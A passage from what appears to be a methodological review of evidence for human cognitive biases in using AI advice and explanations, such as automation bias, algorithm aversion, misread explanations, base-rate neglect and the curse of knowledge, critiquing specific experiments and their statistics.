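The evidence on accountability is thinner. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from making some pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Telling staff that they are responsible for a machine's output may therefore not be enough to make them check it.

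*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. That is partly sensible, because checking then takes more effort. Time pressure has a less consistent effect. Beck and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and colleagues in which people anchored more strongly on AI advice when they had little time. In another experiment, by Shaw and Nave, a 30-second limit made people worse at solving puzzles, with or without a chatbot's help, but no more likely to follow wrong advice. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed 72.3 per cent of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6 per cent without it.

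Some findings about influence do not belong in a catalogue of errors. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted both the opinions in their text and their own opinions towards those it suggested. Without a standard for which opinion the writers should have held, the study shows influence but not bias, though a reader may find it more worrying than a wrong puzzle answer.

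### Citations and other signs of authority

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models can mimic experts through citations, structured answers, assertive phrasing and a confident tone. Ding and colleagues found in an experiment that even random citations raise trust in an answer, but they did not show whether people act on that trust.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded what people did. They had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them, and judged whether each citation supported that answer. They were to judge this separately from whether they thought the answer correct. Finally, they could change their own answer. The results divide sharply according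 to whether a physician thought at least one citation supported CORA:

| Situation | What the physician should do | At least one supporting citation | No supporting citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right | Switch to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 did (77%) | 17 of 50 did (34%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 did (35%) | 23 of 25 did (92%) |

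Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The number of cases is small, but the rate is much higher than 2 of 25.

The physicians in this study were using a good cue that sometimes misled them, so their error does not belong under authority bias, which requires a cue with no bearing on the truth. CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of questions when most of the physicians who rated its citations found at least one supportive, and on 65.8 per cent otherwise. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign the supporting citations at random, so cause and effect may run the other way. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it.

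A matched-pair test would present the same wrong answer with no citation, an irrelevant citation or one that appears to support it, assigned at random. There is even less evidence on tone. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave its wrong answers confidently, but they did not compare it with a hesitant version. For now, the entry for authority bias should state that irrelevant citations raise trust, but leave open whether they make people accept more wrong answers.

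### Rejecting good advice

Chanda and colleagues' counts suggest that the physicians lost more accuracy by rejecting CORA's right answers than by accepting its wrong ones, although the paper's title warns of false reliance. In 61 of the 171 cases where the physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, they did not adopt its answer. They gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in at most 17 cases. With CORA's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so the physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher if they had accepted every answer without reading the citations.

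This would be a bad policy for a clinic. The questions came from existing medical benchmarks, and Chanda and colleagues used only those for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient. On open-ended questions about recently published cases, a version of CORA built on the Llama 4 model answered only 62.2 per cent correctly.

The lung pathologists also rejected correct advice. The published categories leave 428 readings in which they did not confirm, gain or lose a right diagnosis. If their diagnoses in these readings were wrong both with and without the model, as the categories imply, the pathologists gave 460 wrong diagnoses while using it. The model was wrong in only 120 readings, so in at least 340 a pathologist had a right prediction on the screen and still gave a wrong diagnosis, compared with 12 strict adoptions of the model's errors. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues'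 experiment also gave the wrong category for about one in five of the images shown with a right suggestion.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* reports that people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgement and decision tasks, though not when they create content. Where each question has one right answer and everyone sees the machine's answer, people can do worse than the machine only if they overrule its right answers more often than they correct its wrong ones. In an open-ended conversation, another possible cause is that the physician never asks the question GPT-4 would have answered well.

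The classic evidence for the algorithm aversion entry comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015. As Beck and colleagues summarise it, people turn against an algorithm after they see it make mistakes, even when it outperforms humans overall. A general dislike of machines is harder to establish, because Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks.

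The medical experiments show that people give good advice too little weight, but they don't show why. Ibrahim and colleagues list several possible reasons, including distrust after past errors and people's overestimation of their own ability. Doctors who overestimate themselves would also ignore good advice from a colleague, so to show aversion to algorithms in particular, researchers would have to give some doctors the same advice under a colleague's name, as they would for automation bias. The procedure may also contribute, since Chanda and colleagues asked for the physician's own answer first, which seems to make people rely less on advice.

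Declining to use a machine is not always an error either. In Shaw and Nave's experiment on time pressure, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. Without a time limit, this group solved 51.5 per cent of the puzzles. Heavier users solved 80.0 per cent when the chatbot was right and 20.4 per cent when it was wrong, an average of about 50 per cent, so neither group had chosen badly. With the 30-second limit, heavier users averaged about 42 per cent and the others 34 per cent, so relying on their own reasoning did put the others at a disadvantage.

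### Whether one person makes both errors

An average can combine people who accept all advice with people who accept none. If every physician in Chanda and colleagues' study had been one or the other, the share who adopted right advice and the share who resisted wrong advice would add up to roughly 100 per cent. The shares were 64.3 and 64.6 per cent, which add up to 128.9, so at least some physicians were telling good advice from bad.

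This still does not show that any individual made both errors. The 46 physicians faced only 48 cases in which they were right and CORA was wrong, about one each, which is too few to classify a person. Researchers would need to give each physician dozens of cases of both kinds.

The influence of personal traits and circumstances on whether people show automation bias or aversion is better established. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times higher for participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher, and much lower for those who scored well on an intelligence test. According to Beck and colleagues' review of earlier work, people rely more on a system when they see its strengths before its weaknesses, and less after they have seen it fail. Task difficulty and people's knowledge of AI also influence which error predominates.

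The machine's accuracy matters at least as much, because the same habit can produce either error. Suppose a doctor accepts four suggestions in five regardless of whether they are right. If the system is right half the time, then out of every 100 suggestions the doctor will accept 40 wrong ones and reject 10 right ones. If it is right 98 per cent of the time, the doctor will accept one or two wrong ones and reject nearly 20 right ones. An experimenter would report automation bias with the first system and algorithm aversion with the second. Beck and colleagues' sceptics did well at checking emissions figures, but the same scepticism might have made them do badly with the lung pathology model.

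## Testing entries on reading explanations

Designers often attach an explanation to a prediction, hoping people will accept more of the right predictions and fewer of the wrong ones. But people can misread the explanation too. A loan officer who misreads one may feel sure of how the model works and still be unable to say what it would predict for the next applicant. An experiment that counted only accepted and rejected advice would not detect this misunderstanding.

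### What readers see and what they add

Systems explain individual predictions in several ways. Feature weights show how far each fact about a case pushed the prediction up or down. A counterfactual gives the smallest set of changes that would have produced a different prediction. A response curve shows how the prediction would change if one feature varied while the others stayed the same. Some systems print if-then rules, and language models can write a rationale in prose.

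In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants studied one explanation at a time and answered four questions from it alone, although no single explanation contained all four answers. They usually read the stated information correctly, but when an answer was missing, they rarely noticed and worked one out from their own assumptions about the explanation.

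| Explanation | What it states | What participants wrongly inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | How far each feature raised or lowered this prediction | How the prediction would change if a feature's value rose (4 of 9) |
| Counterfactual | The smallest set of changes that would give a different prediction | Which features mattered most to the original prediction (7 of 9) |
| Response curve | How this prediction changes as one feature varies | Which features mattered most to the current prediction (9 of 9), and how the model treats other applicants (9 of 9) |

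These plausible inferences can easily fail. Suppose an applicant has six loans and the model gives higher scores to people with fewer. The number of loans then gets a negative weight. One participant reasoned that features with negative weights must have low values, so "we need to increase them", but a seventh loan would lower this applicant's score further. Response curves can mislead too. A steep curve for on-time payments means that a change in the payment record would change the score a lot. But if the applicant's record is average, it may have contributed almost nothing to the current score, because feature weights of the kind used here compare each applicant with an average.

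Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, give an example of how a counterfactual can mislead. Cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, but the smallest change that would alter the prediction is lower blood pressure together with more exercise. Someone who sees only the counterfactual may conclude that cholesterol matters less than blood pressure and exercise. They also point out that rules which approximate a model do not show how closely they match it. If a rule agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, a reader who takes the rule for the model itself will mispredict the model's output in one case in ten. The rules in Kliegr and colleagues' catalogue do not have this problem because they are the model itself.

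There is less evidence on prose explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which an AI system's suggestion differed from a person's first choice. When the suggestion was wrong, people with no experience of AI switched to it 73.3 per cent of the time if it came with a text explanation, compared with 40.2 per cent across all types of explanation. People with experience of AI switched 36.9 per cent of the time when given a text explanation. Prose can therefore be very persuasive to newcomers, but these figures don't measure how people interpreted the explanations.

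### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their own understanding of devices and natural phenomena lower after having to explain them. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues adapted this procedure to feature weights in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021).

Participants played private lenders on a website where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The model used seven features, and the website shaded each one red or blue according to its weight. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's risk by 7 percentage points from the overall default rate of 32 per cent. Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and 107 others worked alone online. Both groups rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after exploring the explanations,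 after writing 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, after a test, and after seeing their test results. The online group also rated it at the start, when they had seen only predictions.

| Stage | Supervised group (mean rating) | Online group (mean rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | No rating | 4.33 |
| Feature weights | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Written account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
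| Test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Sixty-three per cent of the supervised group and 72 per cent of the online group lowered their rating between seeing the feature weights and seeing their results. Chromik and colleagues conclude that people who rely on such explanations are prone to the illusion.

The stages of the decline make this less clear. According to Rozenblit and Keil, people discover the gap in their understanding when they try to explain. That happened in the supervised group, whose average rating fell by 0.65 points after the written account. The online group's average fell by a statistically insignificant 0.14 points at that stage, then by almost a full point after they saw on the website how many questions they had got right. People might lower their ratings after learning of a poor score, whatever had made them overconfident. The online group also spent less time on their written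 accounts (an average of 6.7 minutes, compared with 10.9 for the supervised group), so they may not have tried hard enough to find the gaps. The supervised group may also have been more modest because somebody was watching.

The online group had most of its excess confidence before seeing any explanations. Its average was already 4.33 and rose by only 0.42 afterward. Some of that increase may have come from spending more time with the predictions, since no comparison group spent the same extra time without explanations.

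Participants scored poorly on the test, answering 2.85 of the eight questions correctly in the supervised group and 2.66 online. Guessing would have given 1.86. But the scale defined a rating of 4 as understanding the relative importance of the features, while six of the questions asked for the model's prediction to within a band of about 20 percentage points. Someone could rank the features perfectly and still get those questions wrong. A catalogue entry needs a test that matches what people claim to know and a comparison group, such as people shown weights shuffled at random between features. If the real weights raised people's ratings more than the shuffled ones did, but raised their scores by less than the ratings implied, the excess in the ratings would be an illusion caused by the explanation.

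### Inferring more than an explanation states

Over-interpretation is easier to test than the illusion of depth, because an experimenter can ask a question that the explanation does not answer and offer "cannot tell" as a choice. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) did this with 200 participants. People were especially likely to misread explanations they found easy to understand, and they tended to be overconfident when they did.

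After their interviews, Xuan and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 316 participants. Each person saw either feature weights or response curves for two sample applicants, then answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of the questions. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". A control group saw the explanation with a brief note on what it showed. A second group could also question a chatbot that pointed out when an explanation could not support an answer. A third group's chatbot did the same, then showed another explanation that could. Nobody could use the chatbot while answering the test questions.

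| Group | "Cannot tell" questions right, feature weights (%) | "Cannot tell" questions right, response curves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and note | 28.7 | 16.4 |
| Chatbot that states limits | 49.7 | 34.3 |
| Chatbot that states limits and shows another explanation | 65.7 | 60.6 |

Participants who used the chatbots learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than just choosing "cannot tell" more often. Choosing it more often could have raised their overall scores, because answering "cannot tell" to all ten questions would have scored 60 per cent, while the control group averaged 40.1 per cent with response curves. But it should also have lowered their scores on the four answerable questions, and with feature weights those scores rose from 67.6 to about 80 per cent.

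The standard for this entry is strict because it counts every definite answer to a question the explanation can't answer as an error. A feature with a steep curve may often be important, and most people can guess that paying on time helps a credit score. Such guesses may be good heuristics, but it is a mistake to treat them as something the explanation has established. A fairer test would also ask how sure people are and check how often their inferences are right.

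### Order effects and what a null result means

Psychologists have often found that the order in which people receive information affects their judgment. Nourani and colleagues found that people relied too much on a system if they saw its correct outputs first. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether order also matters when people correct a model's explanations to improve the model.

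Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box marking where a fictitious model had detected a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 images, and the model was right on 60 per cent of them in every condition. For one group its accuracy rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second, for another it fell from 80 to 40, and for a third it stayed constant.

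The order of the errors made almost no difference to how well people placed the boxes, with average accuracy of 76, 76 and 75 per cent in the three groups. The clearest effect was on difficult images with a misplaced box. People who had seen most of the errors early placed final boxes that overlapped the model's by 19 per cent on average, compared with 24 per cent in each of the other groups. Even perfect answers would have overlapped by about 12.5 per cent, because half the misplaced boxes covered a quarter of the face. Early errors seem to have made people somewhat less willing to follow later ones, but only when the face was hard to find.

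In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images and believed that the model had been updated in between. Its accuracy in the first session was 40, 60 or 80 per cent, and the second session was the same for everyone. In the second session, people agreed with the model an average of 63, 62 and 61 per cent of the time, respectively, and the model's accuracy in the first session had no significant effect. Ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness did not differ significantly in either experiment.

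A null result is useful to a catalogue if it limits how large the bias could be. In the first experiment, the groups with rising and falling accuracy rated the model 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7 on average. The published standard deviations and group sizes give a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.19 to 0.33 for the difference, so an effect of half a point is unlikely under these conditions. With ten people in each group, the same averages would not have ruled out a difference of a whole point.

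The result should narrow the entry for order effects without removing it. Nourani's participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system, whereas Pesenti and colleagues let people check every explanation by looking for a face. First impressions may matter more when people cannot check explanations this way. The entry could record a small effect on hard cases within a session, and no detected effect between sessions when people believe the model has changed. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations because they were told of an update. To test this, researchers would need a group who began the second session without being told of one.

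### Base rates in the reader and the model

Suppose a model inspects 10,000 machine parts, of which 1 per cent are faulty. It catches 90 per cent of the faults and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound parts:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged parts, about 15 per cent, are faulty. An inspector who reads "catches 90 per cent of faults" as "a flagged part is 90 per cent likely to be faulty" has neglected the base rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* cites research in which doctors make the same mistake with screening tests.

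The model can also have the wrong base rate built in. A flag is 18 times as likely for a faulty part as for a sound one (90 ÷ 5), so by Bayes' rule the odds of a fault after a flag are 18 × 1/99, or about 0.18, which is the same 15 per cent. If the developers trained the model on data in which half the parts were faulty, it would in effect start from even odds and, after the same evidence, report odds of 18 to 1, or about 95 per cent. An inspector who knows the real base rate can correct this figure, but will see no reason to if they neglect base rates.

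A model may also predict one outcome too often because the others were scarce in its training data, a problem called class imbalance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested how this combines with base-rate neglect in 46 people, who diagnosed 120 fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw a model's advice and could then revise their answer. For half the patients, the advice came from a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and for the rest it came from a model trained on about 90 per cent dengue cases. Half the advice from each model was wrong.

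Advice from the balanced model multiplied the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 0.79, while advice from the unbalanced model multiplied them by 1.58 (0.79 × 2.00). Over repeated trials with the unbalanced model, participants also became more likely to choose dengue before they saw the advice. The paper interprets this as the model's bias reinforcing participants' own neglect of base rates.

Before the advice, participants chose influenza about as often as a cold (odds ratio 0.94, not significantly different from 1). This is evidence of base-rate neglect, because people who used the base rates should have chosen colds far more often. The paper finds little neglect for dengue, since participants chose it significantly less often than a cold, but this seems to understate the neglect. The odds ratio of 0.63 implies that participants diagnosed roughly a quarter of the patients with a disease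 they had just read was very rare. The symptoms carried some information, but probably not enough to justify that many dengue diagnoses.

The experiment also judges participants by two standards that can conflict. The researchers generated equal numbers of cases of each disease before selecting the patients, so dengue was the correct answer for many of them. A participant who changed a cold to dengue on correct advice would score well for appropriate reliance but add to the evidence of base-rate neglect. When their first answer was wrong, people adopted correct advice from the unbalanced model in only 12 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for the balanced model. The paper treats this as under-reliance, but some participants may have reasonably doubted that so many patients had dengue.

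Dengue diagnoses may also have risen later because people saw the tool diagnose dengue repeatedly and reasonably inferred that it was common among these patients, especially if they thought the tool was accurate. The analyses of how the two biases combine were exploratory, because the researchers had changed their methods after registering their plan. A catalogue could list the combination as a candidate, but confirming it would require a larger experiment in which the patients' diseases matched the stated base rates.

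### Confirmation bias

Readers may also use an explanation to support what they already believe. *What's the Difference?* (2026) draws on a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson to list four conditions that strengthen confirmation bias: a firm commitment to the initial belief, ambiguous evidence, a credible source, and a wish to reach a particular conclusion. An explanation that leaves much unstated can easily serve as the ambiguous evidence.

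Some of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed behaved this way. After answering questions using each explanation separately, they saw all three side by side, which gave them enough information to correct their mistakes. One participant had ranked the features by the shape of their response curves, and thought the feature weights confirmed that this method was valid. Another could not make sense of the weights and kept using only the curves. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) reports that participants in a study of 32 people read some parts of detailed explanations and overlooked others. The paper calls this consistent with confirmation bias, but skimming could also explain it. To separate the two, researchers could randomly give people a favourable or unfavourable first impression, then show everyone the same explanation with equally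 strong evidence on both sides. Confirmation bias would move the two groups' opinions further apart.

Experiments on advice give reasons to doubt the strongest version of this entry, in which people ignore whatever contradicts them. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that in 21.0 per cent of all responses, participants reversed their position to match an AI system that disagreed with them, and in another 9.0 per cent they weakened their position. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from 377 people, recorded before and after an AI system recommended "over 21" or "under 21". People who were nearly certain changed their beliefs more when the recommendation contradicted them than when it agreed with them.

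Even an unbiased person can change their confidence by different amounts after agreement and disagreement. Suppose somebody is 95 per cent sure of an answer, and the advice they get is right 80 per cent of the time whichever answer is true. By Bayes' rule, agreement should raise their confidence to about 99 per cent, and disagreement should lower it to about 83 per cent. A person who dropped only to 89 per cent would have given the contrary advice too little weight, yet their confidence would have changed by 6 points, compared with about 4 after agreement. An entry for confirmation bias therefore has to compare each change of belief with the change that the evidence warrants.

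### Why satisfied readers can be wrong

Developers often judge an explanation by asking people whether it helped. One survey statement in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reads "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations." Someone who has read too much into an explanation can sincerely agree with this statement, because they believe they have the answer they wanted.

Such ratings are easy to raise. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations that a language model wrote to accompany charts increased perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 participants. In the study that Anik and Bunt describe, people rated detailed explanations of a system's training data higher than summaries for trust, fairness and understanding, and preferred them despite the extra effort. The researchers also asked participants to criticise the system, but found that the accuracy of these critiques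 was a limited measure of understanding because people could draw different, equally defensible conclusions from the same information.

Ratings can even fall when understanding improves. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, the chatbot that only stated limits raised the share of correct "cannot tell" answers about feature weights by 21 percentage points. Its users gave the explanation a lower rating for sufficient detail than the control group did, perhaps because they knew what was missing. A company that used this rating to choose between the two designs would pick the one that left more people misinformed.

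*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of partly wrong explanations. In it, 200 people predicted a simulated AI system's decisions from graphs with highlighted regions, which overlapped the part that determined the decision by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without it. They predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100. Their ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. In practice, people rarely know how faithful an explanation is, so they can't tell when ratings of it indicate how well people can predict the system's decisions.

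Prediction tests can also miss misunderstandings. Some of these participants predicted the system's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. Accurate prediction may be enough for someone who needs to anticipate a decision, but an auditor checking whether a model relies on a forbidden feature needs to identify the pattern it uses. A catalogue entry on misplaced understanding should specify which of these abilities the reader lacks.

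## Testing entries on judging who knows what

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what someone else knows or will understand. For example, an auditor who has worked out which pattern a model relies on may find it hard to judge what a colleague who hasn't needs to be told. People who use AI can make related mistakes about what information the machine has and how much they could do without its help.

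### The curse of knowledge

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, took the name from a suggestion by Robin Hogarth and gave the bias an exact normative standard. Suppose one person has information *I*₀ and another has *I*₁, which includes everything in *I*₀ and something more. E(*X* | *I*₀) is the best forecast of a quantity *X* for somebody who has only *I*₀. If the better-informed person has to guess that forecast, the extra information should make no difference:

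E[E(*X* | *I*₀) | *I*₁] = E(*X* | *I*₀)

A person with the curse of knowledge instead guesses somewhere between the other person's forecast and their own:

guess = *w* × E(*X* | *I*₁) + (1 − *w*) × E(*X* | *I*₀)

The size of the bias is *w*. Suppose people forecast that a company will earn $2.00 a share, and it earns $3.00. Someone who knows the result and guesses that the forecast was $2.40 has a *w* of 0.4.

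In the experiment, 51 students at the Wharton business school read investment reports on eight companies and predicted each one's 1980 earnings. Other students saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and earned money for guessing the first group's average prediction. Their guesses were biased towards the actual earnings. The report on Diamond Shamrock, for instance, mentioned that an acquisition had cut its 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share. Earnings rose by 29 cents in 1980, and anyone who knows this can easily think the rise was obvious from the report.

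Another 31 students guessed the first group's predictions without seeing the actual earnings and showed no such bias, so the knowledge itself seems to have caused it. Thirteen of the informed students learned the right answer after every guess, but they were no less biased than 19 who did not. But when 18 informed students traded assets that paid out the first group's average prediction, their bias was about half as large.

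The best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge is less informative. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, had people tap out well-known songs for listeners to identify. According to the blog post *Music Monday Can You Name That Tune Most Likely Not* (2019), the tappers predicted a success rate of 50 per cent, but listeners named only 3 of 120 songs. Measuring the effect of knowing the song would also require predictions from people who heard the tapping without knowing the song. If they too expected listeners to do well, ordinary optimism would explain part of the gap.

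Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, made that kind of comparison with a different task. They showed 66 students video clips that alternated between two nearly identical pictures. In one clip, a helicopter's shadow appeared in only one of the pictures. Only 20 per cent of students spotted the difference without help. Students predicted that 58 per cent of their uninformed classmates would spot it when they themselves had learned the difference in advance, and 30 per cent when they had not.

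Even the smaller overestimate came mostly from 13 students who had found the difference themselves and predicted 63 per cent on average. The other 53 predicted 22 per cent on average, which was almost exactly right. For one clip, students could pay 50 cents to learn the difference before predicting. Nineteen did, and all of them missed the true percentage by more than five points.

The bias depends on the type of problem. Loewenstein and colleagues used puzzles whose solutions seem obvious once people know them. They cite earlier research in which learning the answer to a trivia question often helped people predict whether others would know it, because a surprising answer suggests that few people will. A catalogue entry should therefore list the kinds of knowledge it covers.

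### Three forms it could take with AI

None of these experiments involved AI, so the following entries are hypotheses:

| Form | Predicted judgment | Rival explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user omits context | The user expects a good answer to a prompt that lacks a fact only the user knows | The user is saving effort, or believes that the system can look the fact up | Show everyone the same prompt, tell half of them the missing fact, and ask how likely the model is to answer well |
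| A specialist explains a system | The specialist expects more newcomers to follow the explanation than actually do | The specialist is writing for other specialists | Have specialists and recent learners predict newcomers' scores on a comprehension test |
| A reviewer knows the error | The reviewer expects more readers to spot the error than actually do | People overestimate readers' vigilance whether or not they know the error | Point out the error to half the reviewers, ask all of them how many new readers will find it, then count |

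The case for the first entry is mostly an analogy. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to answer a complaint without mentioning that the customer has already had a refund. The manager may have forgotten that the chatbot doesn't know this. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Subramonyam and colleagues on the "gulf of envisioning", the difficulty of writing a prompt that allows for the tool's flexibility and the ambiguity of one's own intentions. But people can also write a poor prompt because they have not decided what they want, which is different from misjudging what the chatbot knows. Whether the omission is an error also depends on the system. If the chatbot can read the company's refund records, the manager may have been right to leave the refund out.

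Loewenstein and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Hinds that offers closer evidence for the specialist's error. Experts on a telephone headset were worse than people with intermediate experience at predicting how long novices would take to learn the basics. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the best-informed person may not be the best one to write the instructions. That is plausible, but predicting how long novices will take differs from writing for them, and an expert could correct the mistake by testing a draft on novices.

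The reviewer's error most resembles what the original experiments tested, since spotting a changed picture is much like spotting a planted mistake. In practice, a manager who already knows about an error in a machine's report may conclude that a human check would have caught it, and approve a procedure that relies on such checks. Researchers can make the same mistake when they decide which cues their participants should have noticed, so it is safer to test how many new readers notice each cue.

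Camerer and colleagues warn that hindsight, a similar error about what one could have known earlier, may lead judges and juries to exaggerate a defendant's fault. Someone who knows that the witnesses in Aarons's brief did not exist may overestimate how suspicious the summary looked. Aarons still had good reason to check the summary however convincing it looked, so this doesn't excuse him.

### What the machine knows

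Chatbot users normally see only prose, but researchers can often obtain the probability the underlying model assigns to its answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with people's confidence in the answer. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

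People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions may be part of the reason. To cover a wide range of model confidence, the researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 was right on 55 per cent of the selected questions and PaLM 2 on 50 per cent. People who expected a more typical mixture of questions would look overconfident in the models.

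The models' probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people scored about 0.59 or 0.60. People's lower score is not necessarily due to a reasoning error, because a reader without specialist knowledge can't tell which answers are likely to be right if the prose doesn't show the model's uncertainty.

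In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is better evidence of a bias, and it belongs under authority bias because people took length as a sign of quality when it had no bearing on whether the answer was right. People did respond sensibly to wording, becoming less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure".

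A designer could therefore match the wording to the model's confidence, but that confidence may be wrong too. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A reader who understood perfectly how confident such a model was would still be misled, but by the model's error rather than their own.

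### From one answer to the next task

People also use a model's success or failure at one task to guess how it will do at another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. They revised it more often after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. Some inferences were badly wrong, as when people who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident about a piece of basic arithmetic that Llama 2 got wrong.

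Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences. They scored eight language models on how well each one's performance matched people's beliefs about it, which they estimated with a statistical model. GPT-4 had the best score when right and wrong answers counted equally, but the worst for a user who would rely on a model only if at least 99 per cent sure it would be right. In that case it scored 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model.

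People may be slightly worse at anticipating GPT-4's errors and still be much better off using it, because at the 99 per cent threshold the score hardly reflects how many answers a model gets wrong. It is close to the average doubt people have about those wrong answers. Suppose GPT-4 got 20 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca got 60 wrong. People's misplaced confidence would add up to about 20 × 0.62 = 12 for GPT-4 and 60 × 0.61 = 37 for Alpaca.

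Such failures may occur because people expect a machine to find the same things difficult as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82 per cent of them and people solved 67 per cent, but how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems people found harder. The effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's performance, so they made some allowance for ChatGPT being different from people.

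Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents wrong answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, a chatbot might explain where to install one, or it might recommend baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Among parents who saw the more humanlike mistakes, 49 per cent later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw the stranger ones. The chatbot was highly accurate, so the second group underrated it. But the parents did not know how accurate it was, and their caution was reasonable if worse chatbots tend to make stranger mistakes.

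Anthis and colleagues found no clear effect of this kind. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five failures, all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid about a cent less than those who had seen it fail on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The pattern may have been easy to learn, because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unhumanlike machine if they can predict what it will do, as they do with calculators.

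The bids also suggest a different error. If participants could write prompts as good as those in the demonstration, the chance to use a tool that succeeded nine times in ten was worth 45 cents, and the chance to use one that succeeded five times in ten was worth 25 cents. Average bids were 27 and 21 cents, which undervalued the more reliable tool by 18 cents and the other by 4 cents. Some participants may have bid less because they disliked the risk or doubted their own prompts.

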